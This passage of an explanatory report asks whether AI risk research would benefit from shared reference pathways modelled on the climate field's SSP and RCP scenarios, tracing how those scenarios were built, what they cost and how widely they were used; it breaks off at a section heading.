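# Shared reference pathways for AI development: would AI risk research benefit from an equivalent of the climate scenarios?

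## What reference pathways are and what problem they address

A reference pathway, or baseline, is a published trajectory of key quantities over time that many studies adopt as their common starting assumption. The best-known examples are the five Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs) from climate research, each of which provides a common set of population and income figures up to 2100. A team studying harvests in India and a team studying heat deaths in Spain can both start from the second SSP, and a reader who combines their results knows that both teams assumed the same population and income growth.

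Research on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) also depends on assumptions about the future. To estimate how much fraud or unemployment AI systems might cause by 2030, or how far a given safeguard would reduce the damage, researchers need to assume how many AI systems there will be by then, what they can do and who may use them. No set of AI pathways has become standard, so each team makes its own assumptions or leaves them unstated. The question is whether the field would do better with a common set.

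### Scenarios, forecasts and baselines

A scenario is an internally consistent description of one possible future, with no claim that it will happen. In its 2021 definition, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, describes scenarios as "neither predictions nor forecasts" (reproduced in McGuinness Institute, 2022). A forecast is a statement of what somebody expects to happen, usually with a probability.

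Climate scientists use a third term, projection, for the climate's simulated response to a scenario. This definition is from a glossary that CPUC, California's utilities regulator, adopted from the IPCC. A projection is conditional. It gives the temperature rise expected if emissions follow a particular path, so it can be correct even if emissions never follow that path. An estimate of AI-enabled fraud in 2030 is also conditional, whether or not the condition is stated.

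A scenario becomes a reference pathway when people other than its makers build on it. For that it needs numbers that modellers can feed into their models, and usually also a narrative that explains why the numbers move together. In AI research, narratives and numbers tend to be developed separately. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes scenario building and risk quantification as often separate lines of work, with most structured scenario work going into safety cases. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that one system is safe for one use in one environment. It can describe that system in great detail without setting any assumptions about the wider world in 2030.

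AI risk modellers already use the word "baseline" in a different sense from climate researchers. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) defines the baseline as the level of cyber risk with no significant use of AI, and compares it with the risk when attackers use AI fully. The difference, called the "marginal risk", is a sensible measure of what AI adds. A baseline in the climate sense would instead state how much AI there is.

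### The climate set

The five SSPs describe a turn to sustainability, a middle road on which past trends continue, a world of regional rivalry, a world of deepening inequality, and fast growth on fossil fuels. Each has a narrative and figures for population, economic output and urbanisation. A separate set, the Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs), gives common trajectories of greenhouse gas concentrations. The number in each RCP's name is the warming effect in 2100 in watts per square metre, so RCP8.5 is far hotter than RCP2.6. Researchers combine the two sets, so SSP2-4.5 is the middle-road society with a warming effect of 4.5 watts per square metre. The SSPs exclude climate policy by design, so a team studying a carbon tax can run its model on an SSP with and without the tax and compare the results. The IAMC's *Scenarios for CMIP7* describes a new generation of emissions scenarios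 from 2026, in which the highest-emissions scenario is lower than in the previous generation.

Reference scenarios were meant for comparison from the start. *Health in the New Scenarios for Climate Change Research*, written while the framework was still being developed, describes them as a means of comparing results within and across research communities. *Enhancing engagement between the population, environment, and climate research communities* (Hunter and O'Neill, 2014) suggests a more modest use. Demographers produce many local case studies that nobody can generalise from, and the SSP parameters could give those studies "a basic level of harmonization", meaning that they would at least share some inputs.

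Medical research shows what happens when studies lack shared inputs. Klepac, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *Climate change, malaria and neglected tropical diseases*, screened 42,693 records and kept 511 papers on how climate change affects malaria and 20 other diseases. Because the papers used different future scenarios, their conclusions "generally cannot be directly compared". The reviewers did not attempt a pooled estimate, and they could not say how climate change will affect the total global burden of these diseases.

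This only partly supports the case for common pathways. Climate research had shared scenarios throughout the period the review covers, but there were several generations of them, and the papers drew on different ones. The studies also differed in design, in the outcomes they measured and in quality, which the reviewers gave as further reasons for not pooling them. So a field can have a common set of scenarios and still produce results that are hard to combine.

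### What an AI pathway would fix

An AI version would have to set values for four things. The variables below are examples, one for each.

| Element | What it covers | Example variable | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Processing power for training and running AI systems | Size of the year's largest training run | Floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic |
| Capability | What the most advanced AI systems can do | Time horizon: the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, that a system completes at a stated success rate | Hours, at 50% success |
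| Deployment | How widely people use AI systems, and how much the systems may do without human approval | People who use an AI system every week | Billions of people |
| Governance | Laws, agreements and company rules that constrain AI development and use | Countries in a binding agreement that limits large training runs | Number of countries |

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has already defined variables of this sort for a set of AI scenarios it finished in April 2025. They include an openly downloadable model trained with more than 10^27 FLOP, AI agents that speed up AI research at least threefold, more than a billion weekly users, and a binding agreement among at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the European Union and China. These are thresholds that the world has either crossed or not, whereas a pathway would need a value for every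 year.

It would also need the values to fit together, since more compute tends to bring more capability, capability attracts users, and a treaty could slow all of it. The think tank's staff rejected combinations they found incoherent, such as an AI arms race between the United States and China in a world where AI fails to speed up AI research, because governments would then have too little reason to race. That judgement is open to dispute, but someone has to make judgements of this kind for four columns of numbers to describe a coherent future.

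### A worked example

Every number in this example is invented. Two teams study AI-enabled fraud. Study A finds that with safeguard X in place, 20 billion dollars of such fraud remain in 2030. Study B finds that with safeguard Y in place, 60 billion dollars remain. An official who reads only the abstracts will choose X.

But team B assumed four times as much AI use in 2030 as team A did. Dividing each loss by the assumed use, with team A's assumption as one unit, gives 20 billion dollars of remaining fraud per unit for X and 15 billion (60 ÷ 4) for Y. If both teams had assumed the lower level of use, they would have reported losses of 20 billion for X and 15 billion for Y. At the higher level, they would have reported 80 billion and 60 billion. Y does better in both cases, and X appeared better only because team A assumed less AI use.

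A careful reader could do this division without a common baseline, provided that both papers state their assumptions about use. But dividing only works if losses rise in proportion to use. Suppose that Y lets through 12 billion dollars of fraud however little AI there is, and another 12 billion for each unit of use. At four units that makes 12 + 48 = 60, which is what study B found. At one unit it makes 24, so X, with 20, is the better choice. Readers can't tell from the published figure whether losses are proportional to use or include a fixed amount like this. Only team B can find out, by running its model again at one unit of use, and with a common baseline it would already have done so.

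The second case also shows why a useful set contains more than one pathway. X is better when AI use is below 1.5 units, and Y is better above that. If two teams both used the same single baseline, they would agree on which option is better but never notice that the answer depends on how much AI is used.

Comparability is the degree to which differences between two studies' results reflect their findings rather than their differing assumptions about the future. A common baseline improves comparability but doesn't remove other differences between the studies. Suppose both teams now assume one unit of use, losses are again proportional to use, and team A finds losses of 20 billion with safeguard X while team B finds 15 billion with safeguard Y. Y might look better because criminals in team B's model give up when a safeguard blocks their tricks, while those in team A's model invent new ones.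 The teams may also define losses differently. If 8 of team A's 20 billion is what banks spend on investigations, which team B doesn't count, then X leaves only 12 billion by team B's definition and beats Y. Running both safeguards through both models would address the first problem and an agreed definition of loss would address the second, but a pathway provides neither.

### Signs of the same trouble in AI research

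Economists who study AI describe a problem much like the one in the fraud example. Estimates of AI's effect on productivity differ by orders of magnitude, and Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, attribute this partly to differing analytical frameworks, which make the projections "hard to compare". They built one economic model and ran it with three sets of assumptions. In the three resulting scenarios, output by 2030 is 1.6, 8.3 or 32 percent higher than it would be without AI. They assign no probabilities to the scenarios, which are meant to make the consequences of different assumptions comparable.

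This is useful, but it reverses the SSP approach. Korinek and his co-authors keep their model fixed and vary the assumptions about the future, as do the users of *GATE* (2025), an AI counterpart to the integrated assessment models that link economy and technology in climate research. Reference pathways keep the assumptions fixed and vary the model. A reader faced with two conflicting papers generally needs both exercises to see how much the assumptions matter and how much the choice of model does.

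Research on misuse often lacks a shared description of the attacker. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that a test of whether an AI model helps criminals or terrorists means little until the testers specify which ones. It cites work at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, on tests of AI in biology, where small differences in participants' expertise and resources can greatly change the measured result. A trajectory for compute or deployment would not supply the missing description. But the paper also argues that researchers can share a description of the attacker without agreeing on which attacker is the real threat, and that doing so makes their disagreement explicit. The same argument applies to pathways, since a team could report its results on a pathway it considers unlikely and add a second run on the future it expects.

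### Proposals for an AI equivalent

The Centre for Future Generations' set of scenarios is the closest borrowing from the SSPs. The Centre calls them "reference scenarios" and lists the SSPs among its inspirations. Its staff started from 25 parameters and kept nine, each either true or false, which allows 2^9 = 512 combinations. They discarded the combinations they judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into roughly ten types.

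The result has limits as a baseline for other people's research. Its makers wrote for policymakers, and they warn that their approach may not suit other studies. For example, they left out futures in which powerful downloadable models exist but large-scale misuse does not follow. They did this because they thought misuse was more relevant to policy and wanted to keep the number of scenarios down, not because they thought such futures were unlikely. That choice is defensible in a briefing for officials, but it would be a serious flaw in a research baseline, because a study of downloadable models would start by assuming that they lead to large-scale misuse.

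In 2024 the research group Convergence Analysis announced a programme to collect published AI scenarios, identify the parameters on which they differ, and test strategies against them. Its review of methods shows how little the existing work has in common. According to the review, one economist built scenarios from a single parameter, the time until AI matches humans in every area. Two scholars of competition law used variables with 486 possible combinations. Another team had 14 parameters and more than 15 million combinations, and a fourth had 26 parameters arranged in a causal diagram. Convergence Analysis argues that no single set of parameters is correct, since the right ones depend on the research question. This is a fair objection to a long compulsory list, but a weaker one to a short common core that each study can extend as needed.

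Other efforts share some of the vocabulary but serve planning. Rethink Priorities, a think tank, proposed a group that would analyse scenarios for many AI safety organisations and send them recommendations. The Foresight Institute's AI Pathways project consists of two detailed futures up to 2035, meant as starting points for critique. Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* describes a July 2026 workshop in Washington where 46 leaders from AI companies, unions and other bodies worked backwards from two scenarios to the steps worth taking now. These efforts may improve decisions, but none of them gives different modellers the same set of numbers to use.

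Two other kinds of proposal are easy to confuse with an AI version of the SSPs. The first is an IPCC for AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) suggested periodic scientific reports under the United Nations, and *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, learn from the IPCC's history. Such assessments review existing studies, whereas researchers use a pathway as a starting point for new ones. The second kind of proposal would add AI to the climate SSPs. A commentary summarised by SEI, an environmental research institute, argues for this because AI could affect every driver in those pathways and quickly make today's scenarios obsolete. Adding AI would help climate researchers, but the argument also suggests that reference pathways for AI would be difficult to build, since they would have to specify how AI itself develops.

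### What evidence bears on the question

The climate record matters most because it is the only long trial of the idea at full scale. It can show what it took to build the pathways, whether studies that used them became easier to compare, and whether researchers kept using a pathway after it no longer matched events. But climate pathways run for decades, and an AI pathway might be out of date within a year. Epidemic modellers and bank supervisors have had to agree on common scenarios much faster, so their experience tests whether the method can work at that speed.

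The rest of the evidence comes from AI itself. A pathway can fix values for compute, capability, deployment and governance only if these can be measured consistently. If published scenario sets differ mainly in presentation, a common core should be achievable, but if they differ over how AI works, a shared baseline may only hide the disagreement. A pathway would also be of little use without enough AI risk models that could take it as input. Finally, publishing a scenario can change the behaviour it describes, an effect called reflexivity. A pathway of rapid AI progress, once endorsed by the field, might encourage companies and governments to race to follow it.

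## How climate researchers built the SSPs, and what it cost

The SSPs belong to the fourth set of common scenarios in climate research, the first that the IPCC did not commission. Researchers took about eleven years to build them, from a first workshop in 2006 to a printed journal issue in 2017. Several of their design choices respond to problems with the earlier sets and look odd without that history.

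### The earlier sets

Climate modellers' earliest common assumption was a doubling or quadrupling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Every group could run the same experiment and record how its simulated climate responded, but the experiment left out human society. As Moss, Edmonds and colleagues recount in *The next generation of scenarios for climate change research and assessment* (2010), the IPCC issued four emissions pathways in 1990, one for business as usual and three with climate policy. In 1992 it added IS92, a set of scenarios that varied population, economic growth and technology but assumed no climate policy. One or two models produced the numbers, and the scenarios contained little about the societies behind the emissions.

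The *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* of 2000, or SRES, supplied the missing stories. SRES sorted futures into four families by whether the world globalises or splits into regions, and whether it puts the economy or the environment first. Many modelling teams then turned the stories into emissions. Like IS92, SRES contained no climate policy.

The process was slow because each group had to wait for the one before it. Researchers wrote the stories first, then worked out emissions, then the concentrations of gases in the air, then ran the climate models, and only then studied harvests, floods and disease. Work on SRES began in 1997 and took about three years. The IPCC could assess the first climate results in its 2001 report, but the impact studies in that report still used IS92, which was by then nine years old. A fuller set of SRES climate runs and impact studies was ready only for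 the 2007 report. By then climate modellers had moved on to newer models, whose results went into the same report. Its temperature projections therefore came from one generation of climate models and many of its damage estimates from an older one. So even though the field had common scenarios, the delay made it harder to weigh costs against benefits.

In 2006 the IPCC decided not to commission another set of scenarios. It would encourage and assess new ones, but researchers would have to organise the work themselves.

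### Starting in the middle of the chain

The researchers' answer, which Moss and colleagues call the parallel process, depends on a fact about climate models. A climate model has no use for birth rates or incomes. It needs the amounts of greenhouse gases and particles in the air over time, plus some data on land cover, and many different societies could produce the same amounts. So researchers could fix the amounts first, hand them to the climate modellers, and work out the societies while the climate models were running. The plan had four steps:

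1. Researchers pick a few concentration pathways, the RCPs, from scenarios that already exist.
2. Climate modellers run their models on the RCPs.
3. Meanwhile, other researchers write the pathways for society, the SSPs, and use integrated assessment models to calculate the emissions that would follow.
4. Researchers pair each society with the climate results for an RCP, adding the climate policy that the society would need in order to get there.

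For the first step, the researchers wanted scenarios that spanned the published literature and were far enough apart for climate models to produce visibly different results. They also wanted an even number of scenarios, because people tend to treat the middle one of three or five as the best estimate. The Integrated Assessment Modeling Consortium, which then had 45 member organisations, drew up the candidates. Of 324 published scenarios, 32 met the criteria and came with data in the right format, and four of those became the RCPs. In RCP8.5 the warming effect is still rising in 2100. In RCP6.0 and RCP4.5 it levels off after 2100, and in RCP2.6 it peaks at about 3 watts per square metre before 2100 and then declines.

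Picking the four RCPs from existing work saved time but made them hard to compare, because each came from a different integrated assessment model with its own assumptions about population, technology and the economy. Moss and colleagues warn that the RCPs are therefore not a consistent set, and that RCP8.5 cannot serve as the no-policy baseline for the other three. The difference in emissions between RCP8.5 and RCP4.5, for example, reflects both climate policy and different assumptions about society. The SSPs had to supply consistent baselines.

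The small number of RCPs also saved computing time. The most detailed climate models divide the atmosphere and oceans into thousands of cells, so every extra pathway takes a lot of computation. For projections up to 2035, the plan used only RCP4.5, because the four pathways barely diverge before then. Modellers could use the saved time for finer resolution and repeated runs, which give a better picture of extreme weather.

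As intended, the parallel process let climate modellers start several years earlier than if they had waited for emissions from the finished SSPs. The RCP data came out in 2009, and the climate projections in the IPCC's next report, published in 2013 and 2014, used them. The second half of the plan went more slowly. Moss and colleagues' schedule ran to 2013, but the main SSP papers appeared between 2015 and 2017.

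### Choosing societies by their outcomes

SRES started with two driving forces, combined them into four types of world and calculated what emissions followed. A designer who works in that order can vary population and trade and still end up with four worlds in which cutting emissions is about equally hard. *A new scenario framework for climate change research* (O'Neill, Kriegler and colleagues, 2013) proposed starting with what climate researchers want to know, which is how hard it would be to cut emissions (mitigation) and how hard it would be to live with the warming that remains (adaptation). The SSPs should therefore differ in exactly those two respects, and the designers should look for social trends that produce the differences.

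This gives a chart with two axes. The first shows the challenges to mitigation. A society may be heading for high emissions anyway, because its population or economy is growing fast or because it runs on coal. It may also lack the means to cut them, such as technology, money and working institutions.

The second axis shows the challenges to adaptation, meaning the social conditions that make a given amount of warming more dangerous. These challenges depend on who is exposed to a hazard, how badly it affects them and how well the society can respond. For heatwaves, they depend on how many people live in cities, how many of them are old, and how good the public health system is.

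Neither axis includes the climate. The heatwave comes from the climate models, the target for emissions cuts comes from the RCP, and the policy for reaching the target comes in a separate package. Each source of uncertainty has one place in the framework, so a researcher can change one without changing the others. Both axes are also relative, so a society in the middle of the chart faces challenges typical for its time, and those may well grow or shrink over the century.

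O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that rich, well-governed societies may be good at both cutting emissions and adapting to climate change, and poor, badly governed ones bad at both. In that case most real futures would lie along the diagonal of their chart, and the two corners off it would deserve less attention. They reply that the two tasks need partly different institutions. Disaster relief agencies and farm advisers, for example, help with adaptation but do little to cut emissions. They leave the matter open, but add that an unlikely future can be worth studying if its consequences are serious.

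Another weakness is that placing a society on the chart requires knowing what makes mitigation or adaptation hard. The designers called their views on this hypotheses, and were less sure about adaptation than about mitigation. Modellers later quantified the mitigation side, but did not quantify adaptation in the main set of model runs. Each SSP's position on the horizontal (adaptation) axis is still largely an expert judgement.

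### The five stories

*The roads ahead* (O'Neill, Kriegler and colleagues, 2015) presents the finished narratives and describes how they were written. Experts first listed the features of society that seemed to matter most for either challenge, using meetings and surveys of expert opinion. The list had six categories: demographics, human development, economy and lifestyle, policies and institutions, technology, and the environment and natural resources. The writers then combined these features into stories, checked whether each story fell in its intended part of the chart, and revised those that didn't. They posted drafts for review and received 38 pages of comments from 18 reviewers.

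| Pathway | Mitigation | Adaptation | Story | Urban share of population, 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSP1, Sustainability | Easy | Easy | Countries cooperate, inequality falls, and people in rich countries come to care less about growth and more about well-being | 92% |
| SSP2, Middle of the road | Medium | Medium | Trends follow typical historical patterns, and progress is uneven | 80% |
| SSP3, Regional rivalry | Hard | Hard | Nationalism returns, countries raise trade barriers, and spending on education and technology falls | 60% |
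| SSP4, Inequality | Easy | Hard | A well-educated, globally connected elite pulls away from everyone else | 92% |
| SSP5, Fossil-fueled development | Hard | Easy | Markets, schooling and cheap fossil fuels bring rapid growth almost everywhere | 92% |

SSP4 and SSP5, which each pair a hard problem with an easier one, took the most invention. In SSP5 people are rich, educated and protected by heavily engineered infrastructure, so they cope well with a changing climate, but they burn a great deal of coal, oil and gas. In SSP4 emissions are easier to cut because a small governing and business class can act quickly and has low-carbon technology available, but large parts of the population have little money and no access to effective institutions, so they would suffer badly from floods or drought. Earlier scenario sets had hardly covered a world like SSP4, and the researchers defended it at greater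 length than the others, using research on schooling, wages and political power. Their assumption is milder than the scenario's name suggests, because the global middle class still grows, though much less than in one forecast they cite, which had it rising from 1.8 billion people in 2009 to 4.8 billion in 2030.

The SSP group chose five pathways, although the RCP group had deliberately chosen an even number to avoid a middle case. O'Neill and colleagues explain that an even number had not always worked, since users of earlier sets sometimes still picked one scenario and treated it as the most likely. They preferred to supply a middle case openly, which also kept the other four from drifting towards the centre of the chart. They insist that SSP2 is no more likely than the rest, and point out that real emissions had often run close to the top of the range in earlier sets. The label "middle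 of the road" could still lead a hurried reader to treat SSP2 as the most likely.

### From stories to numbers

*The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways and their energy, land use, and greenhouse gas emissions implications* (Riahi, van Vuuren and colleagues, 2016) describes how researchers turned narratives, such as a story about resurgent nationalism, into inputs that computer models could use. Groups of five to ten experts first turned each narrative into tables of model assumptions, still expressed in words, such as whether technology advances quickly or slowly and how plentiful fossil fuels are. Demographers and economists then calculated the basic figures for each country.

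Each SSP has one population projection, built from assumptions about fertility, mortality, migration and education. Women's education has a strong influence because it lowers fertility. World population in 2100 is about 7 billion in SSP1 and SSP5 and 12.6 billion in SSP3, while in SSP2 it peaks at 9.4 billion. Each SSP also has one urbanisation projection, but the same urban share can have different causes. In SSP1 people move to compact cities because these are efficient, and in SSP5 they move to cities because large engineering projects have made them attractive.

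Gross domestic product (GDP) was harder to settle. Teams at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and IIASA, a research institute in Austria that also hosts the data, made separate projections. They agreed on how to interpret the stories but used different methods and got different results. In the OECD version, which became the standard, average world income in 2100 is almost $140,000 a year in SSP5 and around $20,000 in SSP3, in 2005 prices. IIASA recommends that researchers use all three versions to see how much their results depend on the choice.

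Researchers then ran the standard population and GDP figures through six integrated assessment models to calculate energy use, land use and emissions, with and without new climate policy.

| Model | Home of the model | SSPs covered | Scenarios | Marker for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM/CGE | Japan | All five | 22 | SSP3 |
| GCAM | United States | All five | 20 | SSP4 |
| IMAGE | Netherlands | 1, 2, 3 | 13 | SSP1 |
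| MESSAGE-GLOBIOM | Austria | 1, 2, 3 | 13 | SSP2 |
| REMIND-MAgPIE | Germany | 1, 2, 5 | 14 | SSP5 |
| WITCH-GLOBIOM | Italy | All five | 23 | None |

That makes 105 scenarios, far more than a climate modeller or a hydrologist can use. So for each SSP the group named one model's version as the marker, which it recommends to people who can use only one. It chose markers that fitted together as a set and came from models that could represent the distinctive features of each story, and it put the choices through several rounds of review.

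Users can easily forget that a marker is not an average. Riahi and colleagues calculated the average carbon price over the century, discounted to the present, that would hold the warming effect to 2.6 watts per square metre in each SSP. For SSP2, the marker gives about 10 dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide, which is at the very bottom of the range of 10 to 110 dollars across all the models.

The markers also come from five different models, so two markers can differ because their societies differ or because their models do. For example, climate policy leads to a large expansion of forest in the SSP1 marker. The SSP5 marker has no such expansion because the German model behind it does not include tree planting as a response to climate policy, although nothing in the SSP5 story rules out planting trees. The group avoided this problem for GDP by taking all five standard projections from one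 team, but accepted it for energy and land so that each story could go to a model that suited it. Researchers can isolate the effect of society by comparing the SSPs within a single model, but only three of the six models cover all five.

All the data went into a public database. IIASA put preliminary population and GDP figures online in May 2012 and, after comments from users, a revised version 1.0 in March 2013. Because of this staged release, the figures that most impact studies need were available about four years before the journal issue went to print.

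O'Neill and colleagues proposed "basic" SSPs, which had only the minimum of detail and could be ready early, and "extended" SSPs, which others could build later for a region or a sector. Researchers studying Indian farming, for example, can add their own details within the limits set by a basic SSP.

### What the pathways leave out, and how policy comes back in

The SSPs leave out all damage from climate change, as well as climate policy. In SSP5 the world economy grows for a century on fossil fuels without any losses from the resulting warming. O'Neill and colleagues concede that such pathways may be implausible as descriptions of the future. They left out both damage and policy so that researchers could add them and measure their effects. If the income figures in SSP2 already included losses from heat, a researcher who estimated those losses and subtracted them would count them twice. Similarly,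 biodiversity in an SSP can decline because of farming or pollution, but not because of further warming, so that researchers can add the effect of warming themselves.

The line between climate policy and other policy is not always clear. A government may close coal plants to clean up city air, or build wind farms to avoid importing gas, and either step lowers emissions. The SSPs keep such policies and exclude only those that governments adopt because of climate change. The model runs also keep the climate policies that were already in force. Researchers therefore have to make some judgement about motives, and two careful teams could classify the same policy differently.

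A set of AI pathways would run into this problem with governance. If every pathway included a treaty limiting large training runs, nobody could use the set to find out what such a treaty achieves. But pathways with no AI policy at all would be out of date, because some AI policies already exist.

In the climate framework, researchers add climate policy back to an SSP using standard packages called shared policy assumptions. Kriegler, Edmonds and colleagues (2015) set out the idea in a companion to the paper on the SSP concept. Riahi and colleagues then wrote packages for mitigation, which specify when countries start to act together and how well policy covers emissions from land. All the packages assume weak and patchy action until 2020. After that, countries cooperate immediately in SSP1 and SSP4, and gradually between 2020 and 2040 in SSP2 and SSP5. In SSP3, the richer regions join between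 2020 and 2040 and the poorer ones between 2030 and 2050, and policy covers hardly any emissions from farms and forests.

SSP2-4.5, for example, combines SSP2 with a warming effect of 4.5 watts per square metre in 2100. Without new climate policy, SSP2 leads to about 6.5 watts, so the modeller adds the SSP2 policy package and tightens it until the figure falls to 4.5. Climate modellers have already simulated a world at 4.5 watts, using RCP4.5, so there is no need to run a climate model again. A researcher studying floods can take the rainfall from those simulations and the population and incomes from SSP2. Each combination of an SSP and a warming level is one cell in a grid called the scenario matrix, which Detlef van Vuuren and co-authors worked out in another companion paper.

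The shortcut assumes that 4.5 watts leads to much the same climate whichever society produced it. That is roughly right for the world as a whole but less certain for any one region. Moss and colleagues called it an open question how many kinds of society could be consistent with a given pathway, including its geographic pattern. Air pollution is one reason for doubt, because all four RCPs assume that countries pass stricter air pollution laws as they get richer. In SSP3, such laws come late and often fail, so the air contains more particles than in any RCP.

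Some cells stayed empty. For example, no modelling team that tried could bring radiative forcing in SSP3 down to 2.6 watts per square metre. Riahi and colleagues stress that a model's failure to find a solution does not prove the target is impossible in reality, though they read it as a sign of greater risk.

The researchers matched each policy package to its SSP mainly to reinforce the challenges that SSP was meant to have. SSP3 was meant to make mitigation hard, so they gave it the slowest and weakest policies. When model runs show that mitigation is hard in SSP3, the result partly reflects that choice. To measure how much the society itself contributes, a researcher has to hold the policy package fixed and change only the SSP.

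### What it cost

The founding papers and the websites of the database and the coordinating committee don't give a total cost, but they document the time, meetings and people involved fairly well. The University of Washington's *Background information*, a page on the history of the process, lists most of the meetings below.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2006 | Researchers hold a first workshop, and the IPCC decides not to commission new scenarios |
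| September 2007 | An expert meeting in Noordwijkerhout, in the Netherlands, produces a roadmap |
| 2009 | The RCP data come out |
| November 2010 | A workshop in Berlin adopts a single framework for the SSPs |
| 2011 | A special journal issue documents the RCPs, and a meeting in Boulder, Colorado, adopts draft narratives |
| May 2012 | Researchers discuss the drafts and first numbers in The Hague, and preliminary data go online |
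| March 2013 | Version 1.0 of the database appears |
| February 2015 | The final narratives appear online |
| September 2016 | The overview of the model results appears online |
| 2017 | The special issue on the SSPs goes to print |

The RCPs took about five years from the first workshop to full documentation, and the SSPs took eleven. SRES took roughly ten years from the start of work to the first IPCC report that made full use of it. The parallel process was therefore no faster overall, but it let people use each part as it became ready, which is probably the more useful lesson for a field that needs scenarios soon.

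Many people took part in the work, though a much smaller group coordinated it. More than 150 researchers attended the 2007 meeting. The narratives paper has 12 authors. The overview of the model results has 46, from 16 institutions in Europe, the United States and East Asia, and it introduces a special issue with 14 further articles. If each of the 46 had given only three months to the project, their time alone would total more than 11 person-years. The true figure must be much higher, because it would also include the meetings, the reviews and the climate modelling.

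Much of the expense never appeared as a cost of the SSPs, because the integrated assessment models already existed, institutes in six countries were paying to maintain them, and climate modellers were going to run a new round of simulations anyway. Moss and colleagues cite saving computing time as a reason for having only a few RCPs, but they don't quantify the saving. A field without comparable models would have to pay for them first, or settle for pathways with far fewer numbers. Well over a thousand studies have used the SSPs, so the cost per study is small even on a high estimate of the total.

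The pathways also need upkeep, which is the job of the International Committee on New Integrated Climate change assessment Scenarios (ICONICS). Researchers formed it to coordinate the development and use of the SSPs. It has 20 members, including two co-chairs, and seven of the 20 were among the 12 people who wrote the narratives. This continuity has advantages, but it also means that the framework depends heavily on a few individuals. Since 2019 there has been a large scenarios conference every three years, most recently in Leeds in June 2025.

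The numbers also have to be updated. IIASA released version 2.0 of the database in December 2018, which added a lower target of 1.9 watts per square metre and corrected for recent trends. New population and GDP figures did not follow until May 2025, twelve years after the first full release, and the matching energy and emissions runs were due in 2026. A gap that long is tolerable for a quantity like world population, which changes slowly.

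A more thorough review has now begun. It will run from 2026 to 2030 and could lead to anything from a minor update to a complete redesign, according to the project's home page, University of Denver's *Scenario Evolution Process*. The volunteer researchers who launched it are seeking money for workshops, part-time coordinators and technical staff, and travel by participants from poorer countries. After twenty years, the people who maintain the SSPs still have to raise funds for coordination, even though the IPCC uses the pathways.

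## Whether shared pathways made climate studies comparable

The case for the SSPs rests on the claims that researchers used the pathways, that their studies became easier to compare, and that assessments improved as a result. The evidence that researchers used the pathways is strong. The evidence on comparability is mixed, because shared assumptions removed some differences between studies but left large ones in place. The evidence that assessments improved is mostly testimony from people who wrote them.

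### How much researchers used the pathways

NASA's *Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs) Literature Database, v1, 2014-2019* lists 1,360 articles. Its compilers searched Google Scholar, checked the results by hand for papers that made substantial use of the SSPs, and recorded which SSPs and RCPs each paper used. Researchers involved in the framework then tallied which parts of the framework the studies had used, and counted slightly more than 1,370 analyses.

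| Part of the framework | Studies that used it | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|
| Population projections | More than 890 | 65% |
| GDP projections | More than 780 | 57% |
| An SSP combined with an RCP | More than 700 | 51% |
| Narratives | More than 580 | 42% |
| Urbanisation projections | More than 160 | 12% |
| Education projections | More than 60 | 4% |

Most researchers wanted the simplest numbers in the climate pathways. Fewer than half used the narratives, which had taken years of workshops to develop, and hardly anyone used the education figures. A set of AI pathways with a few well-made numbers might therefore satisfy most users.

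Researchers also favoured some pathways over others. SSP2 had a 30 percent share, although its designers had insisted that it was no more likely than the other SSPs. Among the concentration pathways, RCP8.5 had the largest share, at 29 percent, partly because the physical effects of warming are easier to detect in a very hot future.

Use has grown quickly since then. *Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs) Literature Database, Version 2, 2020-2021 (Preliminary Release)*, by Green, Fagerström and colleagues, lists 1,575 articles from those two years, more than from the previous six. Its compilers searched more catalogues than those of the first version, so some of the increase may come from the wider search. Carole Green presented results for the first 1,133 of these papers at a June 2022 conference, described in IIASA's *Forum on Scenarios for Climate and Societal Futures* (2022). About 80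 percent of the papers dealt with climate risks, and far fewer with cutting emissions or adapting. The number of papers using only one SSP was growing. Like the fraud teams with a single baseline, researchers who use only one SSP can't tell whether their conclusion depends on the society they chose.

Counts like these are weak evidence that studies are comparable. One team might combine SSP3's population projections with its own income forecast, while another combines SSP3's income projections with today's population. Both would count as SSP3 studies, though they use different figures for population and income.

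The pathways clearly let individual teams separate the effect of society from the effect of the climate. In one set of projections, the number of people exposed to several climate risks at once roughly doubles between 1.5 and 2 degrees of warming, and doubles again at 3 degrees. But among people vulnerable to poverty, exposure is 8 to 32 times higher in SSP3 than in SSP1. Researchers could hardly have measured this difference without an agreed pair of contrasting societies. Studies of health, food, water and buildings have often also found that social development can matter more than the amount of warming.

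### How to split a spread of results

To find out why different teams' results still differ, researchers take a large collection of model runs and work out how much of the spread comes from each source. They usually measure spread by the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. As an example with invented numbers, suppose two models each project solar power in 2050 under a loose and a strict climate target.

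| | Loose target | Strict target | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| Model B | 80 | 100 | 90 |
| Average | 60 | 80 | 70 |

The four results lie 30, 10, 10 and 30 from the overall mean of 70, so the variance is (900 + 100 + 100 + 900) ÷ 4 = 500. The two models' averages each lie 20 from the mean, so the choice of model contributes 400 of that variance. The averages for the two targets each lie 10 from the mean, so the choice of target contributes 100. The choice of model therefore accounts for 80 percent of the variance and the target for 20 percent.

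But in both models, the strict target adds 20 units. When the choice of model accounts for a large share of the spread, readers should not compare one team's total with another's, though the teams may still agree about the effect of policy. If the strict target added 20 units in model A and 60 in model B, the teams would disagree about that effect too, and part of the spread would come from the combination of model and target, which statisticians call an interaction.

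### When nearly everyone used the same society

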